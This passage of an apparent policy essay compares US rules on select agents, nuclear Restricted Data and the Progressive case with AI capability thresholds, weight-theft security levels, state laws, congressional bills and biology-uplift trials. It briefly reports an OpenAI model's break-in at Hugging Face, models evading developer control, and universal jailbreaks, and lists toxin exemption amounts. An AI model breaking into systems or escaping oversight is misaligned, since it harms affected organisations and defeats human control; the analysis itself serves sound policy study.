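- how contagious the agent is and how it reaches people;
- whether drugs and vaccines exist and how well they work;
- anything else it thinks appropriate, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups.

HHS must also consult scientific experts and review the list at least every two years. The criteria call for judgment, and competent scientists could disagree about a borderline virus. Once HHS has decided, though, a laboratory only needs to identify what it holds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *HHS select agents and toxins* had 36 entries in August 2026, including abrin and the plague bacterium. Nine of them are "Tier 1" agents, which carry extra requirements.

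The statutory standard for listing select agents is closer to the Pentagon's abandoned 1992 wording than to its current "imminent threat" test, yet the current directive covers the select agents as a class. HHS drew up its list to decide which laboratories should register and how they should secure the agents. The Pentagon then used the list to help decide when deadly force is justified to stop a theft, and nothing in the directive suggests that anyone checked which agents would justify it. If an agency drew up a list of dangerous AI models for testing or reporting, that list could be reused in the same way.

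Listing an agent imposes duties similar to the nuclear ones, but lighter. Laboratories must register, give access only to people with a legitimate need, and report thefts promptly. They submit those people's names to the Attorney General, whose staff check them against criminal, immigration and national security databases at least once every five years. Civil penalties for breaking the rules can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, and possessing a listed agent without registering can be a crime. The statute requires security in proportion to the risk and doesn't mention deadly force.

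For toxins, which are poisons and can't reproduce, HHS sets amounts below which the rules mostly don't apply:

| Toxin | Largest exempt amount |
|---|---|
| Botulinum neurotoxins | 1 mg |
| Staphylococcal enterotoxins (subtypes A–E) | 100 mg |
| Conotoxins (the listed short, paralytic kind) | 200 mg |
| Saxitoxin, tetrodotoxin | 500 mg each |
| Abrin, ricin | 1,000 mg each |
| Diacetoxyscirpenol, T-2 toxin | 10,000 mg each |

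Each limit applies to the amount under the control of one lead researcher, treating physician or veterinarian, or commercial manufacturer or distributor, so several lead researchers in one building may each have an exempt supply. Anyone transferring a toxin under the exemption must still document who is receiving it and why.

An exempt amount can still be dangerous. By common estimates, about 70 micrograms of botulinum toxin is a lethal dose if swallowed, so a milligram could in theory kill fourteen people, and far more if inhaled. HHS evidently chose these amounts to allow ordinary research while preventing anyone from secretly accumulating enough for a large attack. Regulatory thresholds always depend partly on how much burden regulation would impose, so they don't mark the point where danger starts.

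Living agents have no exempt amount. A single viable virus can become billions, so its weight is no guide to the harm it could do. HHS also exempts no amount of nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, or of those that encode a listed toxin if a cell or a test tube can use them to make it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* confirms that any amount of the toxin-encoding kind counts, so the DNA for making ricin has no exemption, even though ricin itself has a one-gram exemption. This is as close as pathogen law comes to regulating information, and regulators stopped using quantity thresholds once the dangerous thing could be copied.

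HHS can also take a weakened ("attenuated") strain off the list. The laboratory applies in writing with scientific evidence, and HHS grants the exclusion if it decides that the strain does not pose a severe threat. But if anyone manipulates the strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, the full rules apply again. (A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is a little like an attenuated strain, with the difference that a thief can often undo the training cheaply.)

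The Code of Federal Regulations also excludes agents in their natural environment, so a rancher whose land has plague-carrying ground squirrels needn't register. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, isn't on the list, although some laboratory hybrids of it with the original SARS virus are. SARS-CoV-2 has killed millions of people, but it circulates so widely that restricting access to laboratory samples would protect hardly anyone. HHS was in effect considering marginal risk, which here is the danger that laboratory samples add to that of the virus already in circulation.

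### Restricted Data: secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act has a separate class of information called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers often call Restricted Data "born secret" because the Act treats it as secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them. The government reads the Act to cover even an idea that a private physicist works out without seeing a classified document.

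The definition of Restricted Data contains no threshold of danger or amount. It can cover a single sentence or a thousand-page report on a reactor design that would help nobody make a bomb. Congress presumed that everything in the field was dangerous and left officials to release what they could "without undue risk". Passing on Restricted Data can bring life in prison if the person intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and up to ten years if they only have reason to believe it will have that effect.

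DOE's rules on force treat weapons information differently from nuclear material. Its guards protect classified matter as well as plutonium, and the Code of Federal Regulations lets them make arrests for Restricted Data crimes. But the section on deadly force lists only nuclear weapons, nuclear explosive devices and special nuclear material. A guard may therefore arrest someone for stealing the design of a hydrogen bomb but may not shoot the thief for that alone. The guard could shoot if the thief posed a significant threat to life, for example by drawing a gun.

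This is the best available evidence of how US law has treated dangerous information compared with dangerous material. It counts against treating model weights as inherently dangerous property merely because of what someone could learn from them, but it doesn't settle the matter, because weights, unlike a blueprint, can be run to perform tasks.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article by a freelance journalist, Howard Morland, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and tours of nuclear plants. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and asked a federal court to forbid its publication under the Atomic Energy Act's injunction provision.

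American courts almost never block publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren had to decide whether publishing Morland's article would cause that kind of damage.

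The scientists disagreed. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb, supported the government. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, said that a competent physicist could derive the main ideas from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors. Warren accepted that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes large-scale industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and develop one faster.

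In today's terms, Warren found that the article could give a state some uplift, of unknown size. He granted the injunction anyway, because a mistake in the magazine's favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The size of the harm made up for doubt about whether it would happen. Under the Pentagon's definition of inherently dangerous property, it can't. The remedy was also much milder, since if Warren was wrong, a magazine had to hold an article for a few months. He might well have wanted better evidence before authorizing deadly force against Morland.

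The injunction lasted about six months. An investigator working for the magazine's side found a report containing highly sensitive weapons information, which officials had declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons, described much of the same design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on September 16, 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

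No appeals court ever ruled on the injunction, so the case is weak authority even for what Warren decided. The case also concerned a writer's right to publish what he had worked out for himself, and someone who breaks in and copies a company's weights has no comparable right. It is still the closest precedent for controlling something dangerous that people can copy. The government had a strict statute, a sympathetic judge and some of the country's best physicists, but it lost control of the information because other people could work it out and one of them mailed it to the press.

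### Why the material lines work better

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material and test its enrichment, and two honest laboratories will get nearly the same answer. Material can still go missing. In the mid-1960s a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, couldn't account for nearly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, many times a formula quantity. Everyone agreed on what was missing and roughly how much, but investigators never established whether someone had stolen it or the plant had lost it in pipes and waste.

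Pathogens are a harder case because identifying them takes a laboratory. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would remove disease-causing agents from the list of contraband that guards at nuclear sites must keep out, on the grounds that recognizing them is more than a site's security program can reasonably do. Guards can enforce such a ban only if an expert has already labeled the vial.

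Nuclear material also changes very slowly. Plutonium-239, the main weapons isotope, has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a classification made today will stay accurate for decades, and the rules can be old. According to the NRC, its security requirements for Category II material date from 1979. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agency ordered extra security measures for Category I and Category III fuel sites, but it never wrote a full set for Category II because the only licensed holders at the time were small non-power reactors. The June proposal would rewrite the Category II requirements, partly because new reactor designs use uranium enriched to just under 20 percent.

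The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long pressed for tighter nuclear security, attacked most of the proposal as a way to save reactor owners money. But its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) welcomed the Category II changes as recognition that this fuel is more dangerous than regulators had assumed. The notice is more guarded and mostly discusses closing a regulatory gap and giving companies flexibility. People still disagree about where the danger lies near the 20 percent line, and the proposal does not change the 5,000-gram formula. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave November 23 as the target date for the final rule, which does not appear to have been published by early December.

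The pathogen list needs more upkeep, since vaccines improve and scientists build new strains. HHS has amended it nine times since 2005, or about once every two years. That pace is manageable for a list of 36 entries, but it would be slow for AI, where a frontier model can become an average one in less than a year.

Guarding plutonium works mainly because thieves have few other places to get it. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel, and enriching uranium takes long rows of specialized centrifuges, so a terrorist group that fails to steal either material can't make its own. Pathogens are easier to get elsewhere, so locking up laboratory stocks still helps, but less. Some pathogens live in wild animals or soil. In 2005 government scientists rebuilt the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from its genetic sequence, which is why the select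 agent list now has an entry for reconstructed forms of it.

Weapons information is the easiest of the three to replace, as Hansen's letter showed. Publishing the hydrogen bomb's design did less damage than Warren feared, probably mainly because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off, and that takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Anyone could read Morland's article in November 1979, but a reader who wanted to build the bomb still had to steal the material from a guarded vault or build an industry to produce it.

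## The capability thresholds that AI developers and lawmakers use

Capability thresholds are written descriptions of what an AI model can do. They are the nearest equivalent to a physical threshold such as 5,000 grams of uranium-235, which an inspector can check with a scale. The companies that build the models wrote the first capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

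### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields in which the company thinks a model could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has a High level, for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical level, for abilities that could create a new kind of danger.

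| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved |
| Cyber | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal |
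| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI's plainer description of High cyber ability includes meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

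OpenAI rates a model's biology capability by comparing its help with that of the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. A model can therefore be rated High even if a free open-weight model now offers the same help, which makes the rating a weaker guide to how much risk the model's theft would add today. Under a separate rule, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI acknowledges this publicly, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

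Testing begins with automated evaluations, each with a preset score that signals the model may have crossed a threshold. If more evidence is needed, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to extract dangerous help. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available supporting software. This version is much closer to what a thief would have than the public product is. A thief could also train the model further, but OpenAI mentions trying this only if it plans to release the weights. The company treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what the model can do.

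A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test a model, but it doesn't need them to agree with the result.

OpenAI requires models rated High to have layered defenses for their weights, including encryption, tight limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. It promised to halt further development of any model rated Critical until it had set a security standard for such models.

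That promise became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an unreleased model called Astra. It strengthened encryption and other protections for the weights and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

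On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with protections against harmful cyber actions that its *Safety overview* (2026) described as significantly strengthened. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. The company had clearly done a good deal of security work by the release, but it does not appear to have published such a standard by early December. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews before each stage of a model's development and release, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the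 company was holding back.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by one critic, says the Critical cyber level had sounded extremely high and the High level vague. It calls biological and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for hosted models, because a company can withdraw a model once people clearly misuse it. This reasoning doesn't apply to stolen copies, which nobody can withdraw.

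### RAND's security levels

Anthropic and Google rely partly on a scale from RAND's 2024 report on weight theft to describe the protection that weights need. RAND defined each of the scale's five security levels (SL) by the strongest attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | What those attackers have, roughly |
|---|---|---|
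| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who try their luck | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organizations in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

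The security levels measure how well the weights are defended, not whether they are dangerous. They also depend mostly on computer security. RAND listed 38 ways to steal a developer's weights, many of which don't require entering a building where a guard could stop the attacker.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, contains two weapons thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its reports on individual models.

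- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and to use them.
- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The resulting weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

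Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026. The earlier version covered models that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new version looks harder to meet. To qualify, a model would now have to be able to do the work of an expert the team couldn't hire, not just make a team of experts faster. Anthropic also suggests judging what the team would "otherwise" need by imagining that only the AI models of 2023 existed, so its baseline is nearly as old as OpenAI's.

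The policy has no cyber threshold, so Anthropic has no direct counterpart to Astra's Critical rating. The policy's other two thresholds cover AI systems in a position to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely, and systems that automate research. A model would reach the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be reached if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation were a plausible cause.

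In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it commits to do when a model crosses a capability threshold. According to GovAI, it had previously committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It still commits to delaying a model that has reached the research threshold if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained.

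At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, a package of safeguards and security controls. Its 2024 plans for the package, still listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, hardware login keys and fake weights as bait for intruders. At CB-2, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. For the industry, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, which is much more expensive to build.

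Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rival models are just as risky. Anthropic doesn't name the tests that will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It expects developers to make a strong argument from the evidence they have, and concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what counts as a strong argument.

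In May 2025 Anthropic explained why its ASL-3 security did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. For the forerunner of CB-1, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through stolen weights. This weakens the case for classifying a CB-1 model as inherently dangerous property, because the company that wrote the threshold considered theft a small part of the danger. The reasoning applies less well to CB-2, where a single capable team with a stolen copy could be enough to cause the harm.

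### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

In the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind set Critical Capability Levels for weapons, cyber attack, manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the weapons level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is a harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a small chance of a catastrophe can count. Under the Pentagon's definition, a harm's size can't make up for doubt about whether it will happen.

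Google runs early-warning tests and sets alert scores below the level it is worried about, so that it has time to prepare. Company governance bodies review the response. Google recommends security in line with RAND's SL2 for the weapons, cyber and manipulation levels, SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. It therefore recommends stronger security for help with AI research than for help with a biological weapon, although the weapon is the greater physical danger.

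### Which thresholds models have reached

Developers began acting on these thresholds before they were sure that any model had reached one. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the forerunner of CB-1. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That year Google reported that Gemini 2.5 models had set off its early warnings for weapons and cyberattacks, without concluding that the models had reached the levels themselves.

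Some later findings are firmer. In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, according to hugobowne's notes in *CB Threat Models*. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, at CB-1 but not at CB-2. In cyber, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier models High before it rated Astra Critical.

Research automation has been harder to judge. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that it had relied on more subjective assessments than it would like to rule this out.

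A company may therefore apply the same protections whether it has failed to rule out that a model crosses a capability threshold, thinks the model probably crosses it, or has found that it does. An officer who saw only the label would need to ask which of these was the reason. Even a definite finding does not establish how much harm people could do with the model. Estimating that requires studies of how much the model helps people with biological tasks, as well as tests of its cyber capabilities.

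### How state law defines catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
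- It carries out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers storing a model as well as using it, so a developer has to consider theft. It excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. This is a partial test of marginal risk that compares the model with what is available now, not what was available in 2021 or 2023. But the comparison leaves out other AI models, even free open-weight ones.

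Large developers must publish how they assess these risks and how they protect unreleased weights. They judge the risks themselves, and the state attorney general can sue them for breaking the rules. The law requires them to report a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 had a floor of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments brought the act's definition close to California's. OpenAI has adjusted to these laws by publishing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal compliance. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework's floor is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. By contrast, OpenAI's own capability ratings use a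 floor of thousands of deaths.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, described it as a federal version of the California and New York laws that keeps their definitions of catastrophic risk and adds a power to order emergency shutdowns. A new under secretary of commerce would enforce the act, which would permanently override state rules. He complained that it didn't require companies to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level, though he hadn't yet studied the whole bill.

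The AI Kill Switch Act, from the same month, is simpler. According to Asianet Newsable, it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system the department deemed capable of causing catastrophic harm. The department would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, and a company that ignored the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The sponsors cited an OpenAI model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. They also cited Anthropic models whose cyber abilities had led the Commerce Department to restrict access through export controls. Thezvi liked the bill but pointed out that nobody can build a kill switch into an open-weight model, which is also true of a stolen model.

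Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest of the three bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would permanently ban developing, acquiring or distributing systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks, including any that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity or take away human control. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to approve other advanced models, and some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. None of the three bills has become law.

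### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also written its own bill, which it showed to members of Congress and which Politico reported on in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a "foreseeable, near-term risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington. Outside evaluators would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours.

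The complaint that this bar is too high has some force. Baker Botts notes that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The test looks at what a model might do next, so the government wouldn't have to wait for bodies, but it would have to convince a judge that a harm unlike any before it was close. The reported list also leaves out chemical weapons, which California's includes. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* called the conditions narrow and objected that AI companies might pay the evaluators who assess them. (The experts it quoted wanted stronger regulation, but they had made their remarks before anyone reported the bill.)

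According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, a company spokesperson defended the proposal by saying it would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". A demanding test makes some sense for an order that could shut down a product with millions of users, but it looks odd beside the Pentagon's rule. A commander can classify property as inherently dangerous because it threatens one person, while stopping a model's release would require a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion, and a judge's agreement.

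### Compute, revenue and spending

Most of these laws and bills also set thresholds based on computing power or money rather than harm. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and that earn at least $500 million a year. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework, the basis for its bill, would cover only developers that build very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

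These figures identify companies that are likely to build the strongest models and can afford the paperwork. Unlike the NRC's gram limits, which roughly measure danger, they don't measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose a developer trains two models with the same amount of computing power but removes virology papers from one model's training data. Both models count the same under the threshold, although one may be far more useful to someone making a weapon. A small model distilled from a dangerous one could also fall below the threshold while keeping some of that model's abilities.

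Revenue is an even worse guide to what a thief could do, because a stolen model works just as well for someone with no income. Thezvi observed that the Kill Switch Act uses a model's past revenue, so a new model would start out exempt, even though he thought its first day was the most dangerous.

### How close these definitions come to "imminent threat"

The table compares the thresholds with the Pentagon's test for inherently dangerous property.

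| Threshold | What it measures | Harm floor | Required likelihood | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Help or automation that increases an existing danger | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A significant increase in risk | Chief executive or designee |
| OpenAI Critical | Ability that creates a new kind of danger | Same as High | A meaningful risk | Chief executive or designee |
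| Anthropic CB-1 | Help for people with basic training | "Catastrophic damages" | "Serious potential" | Chief executive and scaling officer |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Ability to replace a top specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 | Potential | Chief executive and scaling officer |
| Google's weapons level | Help for people with low to medium resources | "Severe scale" | Enough to raise expected harm | Company governance bodies |
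| California and New York | Risk from developing, storing or using a model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Foreseeable and material | The developer, under state enforcement |
| FRONTIER Act | Modeled on the state laws | Modeled on the state laws | Modeled on the state laws | Under secretary of commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | What a system could do | "Catastrophic harm" | Being capable of it | Homeland Security |
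| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ability beyond humans at most intellectual tasks | None needed | None needed | New AI department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk from a model's release or use | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Foreseeable and near-term | Federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Pentagon directive | Threat from property in unauthorized hands | One death or serious injury | Imminent | On-scene commander |

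A reporting rule in California's law is the closest match in wording. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses "an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", it must tell the authorities within 24 hours. As in the directive, a risk to one person is enough to trigger the rule. But the rule applies only after an incident has occurred, and it requires only a report.

Of the proposals that would let the government use force of law against a model, Anthropic's draft is the closest to the directive. Some accounts of the draft use the word "imminent" and others use "near-term". The directive defines "imminent" mainly by certainty, whereas "near-term" is about time. An attack that a trained group was sure to carry out in eight months might satisfy the directive but fail a near-term test, and an even chance of disaster next week might do the reverse. The draft is also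 about a company releasing or running its own model, so a judge could find a hosted product safe without considering what a thief could do with the weights.

OpenAI's Critical levels probably come closest to meeting the directive's requirement that the property itself "would create" the threat. A model that works without human guidance supplies much of the skill that a thief would otherwise need. Astra's rating means that a thief with the right tools and access could use the model to attack well-protected systems without directing each step. The rating doesn't establish that such attacks would kill anyone. The biological Critical level describes a more direct route to deaths, since the model could make the pathogen using connected equipment, but OpenAI has not announced that any model has reached that level.

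Most of these thresholds are meant to trigger precautions early, because developers need months to build better security and have to start before they know how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's policy is to begin work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. If the model turns out not to cross it, the company has spent some money and delayed a product. If the Pentagon borrowed these thresholds as it borrowed the select agent list, a company's caution could lead to a thief being killed over a model that was never very dangerous.

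## Help with biological and other mass-casualty weapons

Model weights fit the Pentagon's definition of inherently dangerous property only if stealing them would make someone a threat to life. Biological weapons are the most frightening way this could happen, because a contagious pathogen could kill millions. Researchers cannot ethically have people try to make a weapon with and without a model, so they measure uplift with substitutes such as harmless laboratory work, difficult biology questions, and written attack plans that experts grade.

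### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). Active Site, a research group, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. Neither group received any training in laboratory technique beyond safety.

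Participants attempted five tasks, three of which formed the core sequence for producing a virus from genetic material. The trial used a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

So few people succeeded that this comparison provides little evidence. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

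After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit, although they put the chance of some benefit at 85.5 percent. The same model put the uplift for the whole core sequence at 1.32, so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.42 by itself for each of the three core tasks, which would give nearly threefold uplift.

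Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group thought less of the models by the end. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes with "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

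The trial may overstate what a novice could do with stolen weights, since Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to arrange all of this alone and without attracting attention. The trial may also understate the danger, because an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get better at using the model, and steal a newer one. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst case.

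### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. If the novices failed because they lacked it, better models might not help them much. But they may have failed because the models gave them bad advice, and newer models could give better advice.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, worked with RAND to analyze the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They looked at one task in which 60 members of the AI group had requested materials and only 12 had succeeded. By the original count, 56 of the 60 had requested the right materials, so the problem seemed to be poor lab technique. But many had also requested wrong materials, and then used those instead. Only 29 people used suitable materials and a suitable method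 in their last attempt.

Counting only people who chose their materials correctly raises the success rate at the hands-on step from 12 in 56 (21 percent) to as much as 12 in 29 (41 percent). The higher figure may be somewhat too high, because these people were perhaps more careful in general. Still, choosing materials was a computer task, and the models often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which seems likely, but nobody has shown how much.

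*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), from another SecureBio group, argues that people overestimate how much inexperience prevents misuse. According to the paper, a novice can learn basic techniques in weeks, while expert judgment, such as working out why an experiment failed in an undocumented way, takes years. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basics. Active Site's trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But nearly everyone who could do some of the steps still failed to complete the sequence.

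### Large gains on screen

Models help novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

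Both studies used models from mid-2025, including some of the same ones, so better models can't explain why the gain was so much larger on on-screen tasks. The difference more likely comes from the work itself, since a novice can submit a model's correct answer without understanding it, but cells die if he handles them badly. Anthropic's own tests followed the same pattern, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). A 2024 laboratory pilot found no sign that the company's model Claude improved people's performance. In a later test, people using Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections wrote better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, with fewer serious errors.

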